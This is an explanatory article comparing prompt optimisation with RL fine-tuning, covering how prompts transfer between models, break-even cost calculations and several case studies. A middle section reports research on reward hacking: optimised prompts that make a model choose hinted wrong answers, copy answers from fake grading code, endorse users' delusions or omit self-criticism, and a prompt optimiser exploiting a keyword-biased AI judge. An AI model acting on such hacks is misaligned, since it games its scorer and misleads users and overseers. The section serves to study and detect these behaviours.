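When a better model comes out, a team can try its old prompts on it immediately, but can't do the same with trained weights. An adapter made for Qwen3-8B doesn't fit GPT-4.1 Mini, so transferring what it has learned requires distillation or new training.

Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to evolve prompts on Qwen3-8B, then tested them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over six tasks rose by 9.0 points, from 53.0 to 62.0, which is about three-quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The transferred prompts also scored higher on average than those MIPROv2 and TextGrad found using GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

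Half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, where the borrowed prompts added 27.7 points. Without that task, the average gain was 5.3 points. On the two mathematics tests, the borrowed prompts added 3.3 and 1.1 points, compared with 10.0 and 5.9 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini.

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about transfer. They used a simplified version of GEPA to evolve prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for two tasks, algebra proofs in the formal language Lean and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They then tried the prompts on three other models and compared them with two handwritten prompts, one simple and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. Their scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 questions per test. On that assumption, these are the numbers of correct answers:

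| Model | Test | GEPA's starting prompt | Evolved prompt | Better handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Algebra | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPQA | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Algebra | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | Algebra | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM 5 | GPQA | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Algebra | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | 29 | 29 | 30 |

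Pandey and colleagues conclude that the optimisation is highly specific to the model. In six comparisons on the three new models, the evolved prompt scored one question lower than the better handwritten prompt three times, tied with it twice, and scored four questions higher once. These differences are too small to show that the evolved prompts were worse on other models.

The two studies also use different baselines. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gain over a minimal starting prompt, while Pandey and colleagues tested whether the evolved prompt beat the better of two careful alternatives. The evolved prompts in *Beyond the Answer* never did worse than GEPA's own starting prompt on a new model, and they gained 3.2 points over it on average, about half of the 6.9 points gained on DeepSeek.

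Whether a prompt helps another model probably also depends on its content. On HotpotQA, the evolved prompt explains what the second search is for, which is useful to any model that lacks this information. Advice that corrects one model's habits may be useless to a model with different habits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives this explanation for its results on ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, where prompts optimised for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4% on average. *APO-DD* (2026) found a similar split within a single task, which was to separate the conversations in a group chat. Task instructions optimised for Qwen3.5-9B mostly still helped Gemma-4-12B, but optimising a different part of the prompt for Qwen usually made Gemma perform worse than it did with the original prompt.

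Other tests of moving prompts between models also give mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the move improved puzzle accuracy in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) moved prompts for questions about images from three models to Qwen3.5-4B. The transferred prompts beat a prompt that TextGrad had optimised on Qwen3.5-4B by 1.2 to 2.8 points, but the paper's own method did better still when run directly on that model.

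Shortening a prompt to suit one model can make it less portable, because other models may need the text that was cut. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts down to what one model needed. The shortened prompt from Gemma-2-9B worked well on all five other models, but the one from Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the others.

### Can people see reward hacking in a prompt?

Both methods optimise whatever score they are given, even a flawed one. Biddulph and Carroll studied whether prompt optimisation makes the resulting reward hacking easier to notice. Their three tasks reward the model for choosing a hinted wrong answer (Hinted MMLU), endorsing the delusions of trusting users (Targeted Sycophancy) and leaving out honest self-criticism (Word Chain).

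GEPA could find very effective hacks. Hinted MMLU has six kinds of hint, such as a black square beside one option or fake grading code. For each kind, the highest-scoring prompt made Qwen3-30B-A3B choose the hinted wrong answer on 94% to 100% of the hinted questions. These prompts received rewards of 0.86 to 0.90, but their true scores, which count only correct answers, were 0.38 to 0.40. In Word Chain, the average hacking rate after optimisation was 47%.

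Those results come from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll asked the reflecting model to look for hacks. Without that request, GEPA still found the hack easily in Hinted MMLU. In each of the other two tasks, only one of the nine runs produced a prompt with a hacking rate above 60%.

The prompts usually described the hack openly. One included an instruction to look for grading code and choose the answer it specified "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". Biddulph and Carroll took cases in which the model had hacked and had GPT-5 judge whether the GEPA prompt or the RL model's written reasoning stated the strategy. In Word Chain, among models that hacked often, GPT-5 found the strategy in 93% of cases for prompts from GEPA runs that included a request for hacks, and in 1% of cases for RL. The rate was only 32% for the one ordinary GEPA run with frequent hacking, so the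 request for hacks may have made the prompts more explicit.

GPT-5's judgements were fairly reliable. Two people each labelled 120 examples, agreeing with the AI judges on 88% of labels and with each other on 93%. Prompts were easier to judge than reasoning. When Biddulph and Carroll repeated the test with Claude Opus 5, it disagreed with GPT-5 on 4% of prompts but 18% of RL reasoning texts. The choice of judge matters most in Targeted Sycophancy, where they estimate that using Claude would have raised the detection rate for the RL models that hacked most from 45% to about 75%.

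A prompt can also help explain what RL has taught a model, because a reflecting model that sees the RL-trained model's answers can put the strategy into words. Developers could also use prompt optimisation to find flaws in a reward before they start RL. But in two of the three tasks, the ordinary GEPA runs often missed the hack, so a prompt that contains no hack is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

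### Does editing the prompt remove the hack?

Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of each prompt that caused hacking. This reduced hacking and raised the true score. It also lowered the flawed reward, because some of that reward came from the hack. RL-trained weights can't be edited this way because they contain no sentences to delete.

How well the editing worked in Word Chain depended on what the editor knew:

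| Word Chain prompt | Hacking rate | True score |
|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 47% | 0.39 |
| Edited with a description of the hack | 25% | 0.49 |
| Edited with only a general definition of hacking | 43% | 0.41 |

With the general definition, Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". This looks like a harmless style preference unless the editor knows that every user asks for a critique, so an editor needs to know what users will ask for as well as what the prompt contains. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

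Long prompts are harder to check, so Biddulph and Carroll also had Gemini remove passages that didn't affect the reward. It could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter prompts stated the hack just as often. One prompt fell from 742 characters to 208.

### What reading a prompt can miss

An optimised prompt shows only what the optimiser had to add. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt contained, so the optimiser did not need to forbid self-criticism, and reading the optimised prompts would have revealed nothing about the problem.

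Instructions can also cause hacking indirectly. One prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy answers from the grading code more often. Another told the model to use words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model began to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll found that such cases were rare and occurred most often after editing had removed the main instruction but left traces of it. They think a careful reader would probably notice them.

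*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a hack that would be easier to miss. An AI judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, and a prompt optimiser exploited this by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose although the explanations were no better. Someone reading the prompt would see an ordinary template unless they also knew how the judge behaved.

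Even reading a whole prompt sometimes gives little clue to its effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for prompts that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. The reversed search added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a plain instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. A reader could see that the trivia was irrelevant but would be unlikely to predict this result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the more general point that people can inspect a prompt's wording but may struggle to foresee what a small change will do.

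The model may also fail to follow the prompt. One kind of hint in Hinted MMLU was a fake earlier answer, which GEPA's prompts told the model to repeat. The model often didn't, because the user's message told it not to rely on its previous response. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted that line from the user's message, the average reward for one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87. Someone who read only the prompt would have overestimated how often the model hacked.

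Biddulph and Carroll tested only one model and chose hacks simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. More complex hacks, such as exploiting a flaw in a coding test, often show up clearly in an RL-trained model's reasoning, so prompts may have less of an advantage with such hacks.

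## When is each method worth its cost?

Training is worth paying for when it saves enough on each call, over enough calls, to cover its extra cost before the model becomes outdated. Training a cheap model to work without a long prompt rarely saves that much. At late-2026 prices, a $1,000 training run would need millions of calls to pay for itself. Replacing an expensive model with a small trained one can pay off after tens of thousands of calls. In both cases it makes sense to try a better prompt first, because a cheap model may be good enough without training.

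### Adding up the cost

Over its working life, an adapted model costs:

total cost = F + N × c + R × F′

F is the one-off cost of adapting the model, including rollouts, reflection calls, GPU time, labelled examples and engineers' time. N is the number of calls, and c is the cost of each call. R is the number of times the team has to repeat the work for a new model, and F′ is the cost of each repeat, which is usually lower than F because the team can reuse its labelled examples and scoring program.

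Leaving repeats aside, training becomes cheaper than prompting after this number of calls:

N = (F_train − F_prompt) / (c_prompt − c_train)

This assumes that the two versions are equally accurate. If training raises accuracy by Δ and each extra right answer is worth v dollars, the saving per call increases by v × Δ. When answers are valuable, this increase can easily exceed the price of tokens. Over a million calls, a gain of two percentage points is worth $200 if a right answer is worth a cent, and $20,000 if it is worth a dollar.

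### What does a search or a training run cost?

The HotpotQA experiment used 6,871 rollouts for GEPA and 24,000 for GRPO. Thinking Machines, which rents out LoRA training on open models, publishes prices that can be used to estimate what runs of that size would cost today. Its *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3-8B at $0.195 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million written and $0.44 per million used in training.

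Suppose each rollout reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Suppose also that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, handles GEPA's 64 reflection calls, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 2,000 each time:

| Cost | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts | $8.14 | $28.44 |
| Training on them | – | $42.24 |
| Reflection calls | $2.56 | – |
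| Total | about $11 | about $71 |

GRPO costs more than six times as much as prompt optimisation, but $71 is a trivial sum for most companies. Labels could cost more than either run. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs two minutes per example, labelling the 450 training and validation questions costs $900. A week of an engineer's time costs even more, and RL usually takes more engineering time because someone has to tune the training and host the resulting model.

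RL gets expensive with long answers, large models and long runs. The CodeIO run of 282,000 rollouts would cost about $830 at the token counts above, but about $4,900 with 1,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens per rollout. Running the 24,000 HotpotQA rollouts on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would cost about $4,100 instead of $71. Most teams also need several runs before one works well.

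Cost estimates based on GPU-hours depend heavily on the rental price. The $10,000 figure for ReTool's training is based on an assumed price of $0.50 per GPU-hour. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts models, charges $8 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. At that rate, the same 20,000 GPU-hours would cost $160,000.

### How much does a long prompt cost?

An optimised prompt adds tokens to every call, and distillation can remove them. If the prompt is 1,500 tokens longer than the original and input costs $0.10 per million tokens, the extra text costs $0.00015 per call. A $1,000 distillation run then pays for itself after about 6.7 million calls.

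Providers also discount text that they have processed recently, and a fixed prompt is well suited to this discount because every call repeats it. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the saving falls to $0.000015 per call and the break-even point rises to 67 million calls.

The table repeats the calculation for several current models. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and, for Gemini in August 2026, Google. They are in dollars per million tokens:

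| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Break-even, no caching | Break-even, always cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 6.7 million | 67 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.03 | $2.50 | 2.2 million | 22 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 333,000 | 6.7 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 333,000 | 6.7 million |
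| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 167,000 | 3.3 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 83,000 | 1.7 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 83,000 | 3.3 million |

Caching matters most for the expensive models, where cached input costs 2.5% to 5% of the normal price. Without caching, a long prompt costs 80 times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Haiku 5.5, but with caching it costs 20 times as much.

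Real traffic falls between the last two columns. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, so caching adds to the cost if calls arrive more than five minutes apart. With Haiku 5.5, if 90% of calls find the prompt in the cache and the other 10% store it again at the higher price, the break-even is about 31 million calls. Google also charges for storage, but only about a dollar a month for a 1,500-token prompt.

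These figures assume that the trained and prompted models cost the same per token, but the trained model often costs more. OpenAI charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. For a call with a 500-token request and a 100-token answer, the fine-tuned model costs $0.00072 without any prompt, while Haiku 5.5 costs $0.00025 with a 1,500-token prompt and no caching, so training would never pay for itself here on price alone.

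Dedicated hosting creates a similar problem. An H100 at $8 an hour costs as much as 32,000 of those Haiku calls, or about nine a second around the clock. With the prompt cached, the equivalent is 70,000 calls an hour.

### Shorter prompts and shorter answers

A team can also save money by choosing an optimiser that writes shorter prompts. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain several worked examples. At that ratio, a 1,500-token prompt from GEPA would replace a 13,800-token one from MIPROv2. On Haiku 5.5, the extra 12,300 tokens cost $1,230 per million calls without caching and $123 with it.

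The 9.2 figure is the largest difference measured, not the average. It also compares two optimised prompts, and GEPA's prompts are still far longer than the single line that some of its searches started from. Solved examples can also be worth their length. They beat GEPA's instructions for most of the small models tested on routing queries.

Cutting output tokens usually saves more than cutting input tokens. Output costs five times as much as input on most of the models above, so a 1,500-token prompt covers its own cost if it shortens the average answer by 300 tokens. If the prompt is cached on Haiku 5.5, it only needs to shorten the answer by 30 tokens. The GEPA prompt instructing DeepSeek to write only the boxed answer may therefore have cut costs as well as raising the MATH-500 score.

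### Replacing a large model with a small one

The saving is much larger when a small trained model replaces a large prompted one. Consider a call that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $0.03. Fireworks AI charges $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for a small open model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which makes the same call cost $0.0007. If a trained small model cost the same to run, these would be the break-even points:

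| Model being replaced | Cost per call | Saving per call | Calls to recover $1,000 | Calls to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol with a prompt | $0.0300 | $0.0293 | 34,000 | 341,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with a prompt | $0.0015 | $0.0008 | 1.25 million | 12.5 million |

The second row matters because a company that now uses GPT-6.2 Sol could also switch to Haiku 5.5. If a good prompt makes Haiku accurate enough, the company gets 97% of the saving without training a model. Comparing a trained model only with the most expensive alternative greatly overstates the value of training.

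0dev's news post *Neon and Castform open-source 4B model for cost-effective document search* reports that an RL-trained model with 4 billion parameters from Neon, a database company, scored 1.447 on document search, compared with 1.369 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neon's model cost $0.000929 per call, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.087338. At that saving, a $10,000 project would pay for itself after about 116,000 calls. However, these are the developer's own figures for its own task, and they don't show how well a cheap commercial model with an optimised prompt would have done.

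They also leave out the cost of data. In *How a 4B Model Beat GPT at Agentic Retrieval*, a Databricks conference session on training a model of this kind, the presenters say the drawback is that training requires hard questions with answers grounded in the documents. They had to build a pipeline to generate and filter them.

RL isn't always necessary for this kind of saving. In *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a large model's best outputs. They report that inference was up to 30 times cheaper and up to four times faster, and that the small models sometimes outperformed the large one. The cost and speed figures are best cases, and the results also come from a vendor, since the researchers develop software for this workflow.

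If the small model needs its own GPU, the number of calls per month matters more than the total. Running one H100 continuously costs about $5,840 a month. At $0.03 per call, 195,000 calls a month would only cover the hosting. With 300,000 calls, the company would save $3,160 a month and recover a $10,000 project in just over three months, if one GPU could handle the load. Fireworks AI shuts down idle deployments after an hour by default, which reduces the bill when traffic comes in bursts.

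Training is harder to justify for jobs that can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. If the trained model's running cost also halves, the saving per call halves too, so the break-even number of calls doubles.

### How long does the saving last?

A trained model has to recover its training cost before the team replaces it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. A distillation run that breaks even after 6.7 million calls would need about 417,000 calls a month to do so within 16 months. If the alternative used cached prompts, it would need 4.2 million a month.

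OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of its models when it retires the base model. It once offered RL fine-tuning of o4-mini for $100 per hour of training, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026. Since May 2026, organisations that have never fine-tuned an OpenAI model can't start, and from 6 January 2027 active customers won't be able to begin new training runs.

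Open models avoid part of this problem, since anyone who has the weights can keep running them. But a team that relies on one training service may have to switch to another if that service drops their model. Thinking Machines withdrew Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and several other models in June 2026, so a team that fine-tuned one of them there can't simply rerun the job with new data.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a given level of capability drops rapidly, partly because smaller models catch up with earlier large ones. The saving from training therefore shrinks over time as the prompted alternative gets cheaper.

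Suppose the saving per call halves every year while the number of calls stays the same. The total saving over all future years is then only 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times a year's saving at today's prices. A project that would pay for itself in 12 months at today's prices will take about 20. If it would take more than about 17 months at today's prices, it will never pay for itself.

Prompt optimisation also needs repeating when the model changes. Optimised prompts often keep some of their benefit on a new model, so the old prompt is a reasonable place to start. Rerunning the search costs about $11 at the rates above, and testing the result costs a few dollars more. This low cost is an advantage for prompting while new models keep arriving every few months.

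### Two recent cases

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) suggests how much a team can save by adapting the instructions to each model. Nambiar did this on a banking benchmark because the same prompt can leave different models open to different failures. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar tested three budget settings and measured success on held-out tasks.

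The 7% figure covers inference but not developers' time. If the frontier model cost $0.03 per call, the cheaper system would cost $0.0021, saving $0.0279 per call. If a week of development cost $4,000, it would take about 143,000 calls to recover that money, and below that volume the frontier model would be cheaper overall. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which may be the hardest part outside a benchmark.

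The second case is a better candidate for training. In *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, Bansal (2026) taught a small Qwen model to plan database queries. Postgres, a widely used database, can usually answer a query in many ways, and its own planner often misses the fastest. With the trained model's plans, 113 complex queries took 44.7% less time than with Postgres's, which is equivalent to the 81% speedup in the title (1/(1 − 0.447) = 1.81).

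The task suits RL unusually well. The database can score a query plan by running it and measuring the time. In Bansal's illustration, the default plan takes 118 milliseconds, a plan that takes 74 earns a reward of +0.47, and one that takes 163 earns −0.32. These rewards match the natural logarithm of the default plan's time divided by the new plan's time. The rollouts are also cheap. Four copies of Postgres ran on a computer at Bansal's desk, while the model trained on a rented machine with two H100s.

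Before RL, Bansal trained the model on about 500 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, because the original model couldn't produce a plan for 99 of the 113 queries and RL would have had few successes to reinforce. Those attempts would have cost about $375 at OpenAI's current prices if each used 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. Renting two H100s at Fireworks AI's rate would cost another $384 a day.

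The 44.7% figure compares the trained model with Postgres's default plans. A buyer also needs to know how a prompted frontier model compares on speed and price, which is why Bansal's experiment includes one as a control. The reward covers only the time the database takes to run the query, but a language model would usually need more than a tenth of a second to choose a plan. This approach therefore makes most sense for slow queries or ones a company runs repeatedly.

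### Which conditions favour each method?

No single condition settles the choice, but several of them can rule out one of the methods:

| Condition | Favours a prompt | Favours training |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | The model is available only through a provider's interface | The team can train and host an open model |
| Number of calls | Below break-even over the model's expected life | Well above break-even |
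| Speed | A prompted model is fast enough | Only a small model is fast enough, and prompting it isn't sufficient |
| Automatic score | Has gaps that someone needs to look for | Has held up against attempts to exploit it |
| Cost per rollout | High | Low |
| Failures | The prompt leaves out a requirement | The model has the skill but uses it unreliably |

The cost of a rollout alone can change which method is worth using. On HotpotQA, GRPO used 17,129 more rollouts than GEPA. At a tenth of a cent each, the extra rollouts would cost about $17. At a dollar each, for tool use or human judgement, they would cost $17,129, and RL would need a very large advantage to justify that.

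If the automatic score may be flawed, running a prompt optimiser before RL makes sense, because the flaw may show up in the optimised prompt. The team should also check the model's outputs.

Companies that need faster responses can sometimes pay for them instead of training a small model. Anthropic's fast mode, available for some models including Opus 5.5, generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Caching also reduces the delay caused by a long prompt. For a service with little traffic, either option is likely to be cheaper than building and hosting a small model.

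The cause of the failures is the hardest condition to judge from a score alone. Examining the failures and running the same task a few times can usually narrow down the cause before any training.

### A cheap order of tests

A team can run the cheapest tests first, and stop as soon as one version is accurate, fast and cheap enough. The costs below use the same token counts and prices as the estimate for HotpotQA:

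1. Set the target and check the score. Decide what accuracy the system needs and what a right answer is worth. Have a person mark 100 outputs and compare the marks with the automatic score. Set aside a few hundred questions for the final test.
2. Write a careful prompt, then try adding solved examples. Read about 50 failures and note whether the prompt left something out, the model made a mistake or the scorer was wrong.
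3. Try the same prompt on a cheaper model and a stronger one. For 300 questions, this costs about 24 cents with Haiku 5.5 and $4.80 with GPT-6.2 Sol.
4. Run a prompt optimiser on the cheapest model that comes near the target, at about $11 a run. Run it twice to reduce the role of luck. If neither run brings a clear gain on new questions, stop optimising the prompt.
5. Have the model that might be trained attempt 200 training questions eight times each. With Qwen3-8B, this costs about $2. RL is worth considering if many questions have both successes and failures. If nearly all attempts fail, start with worked solutions.
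6. If a large prompted model meets the target but costs too much, distil it into a small one. Compare the result with the same small model using its own optimised prompt.
7. If the target is still out of reach, or the small model still falls short, try a short RL run. Start from the best prompt and check held-out accuracy each time the number of rollouts doubles.

Before each step, the team should estimate the most that the step could plausibly be worth:

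remaining calls × (saving per call + value of a right answer × plausible gain in accuracy)

If the estimated value of the next step is less than its cost, including engineers' time, the team should stop and use the best version it has. For example, suppose 500,000 calls remain, training would save $0.001 on each, and it could plausibly raise the share of correct answers, each worth $0.02, by three percentage points. The step could then be worth $800 ($500 in savings and $300 from better answers), which would justify an $11 prompt search but not a week of engineering.

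The same rule can help a team decide when to stop an RL run. Each doubling of the rollouts costs as much as all the training before it, so the team should continue only if the next doubling is likely to be worth that much. The gain from the previous doubling is a reasonable first estimate of the next gain, but it is usually too high once the learning curve has begun to flatten.
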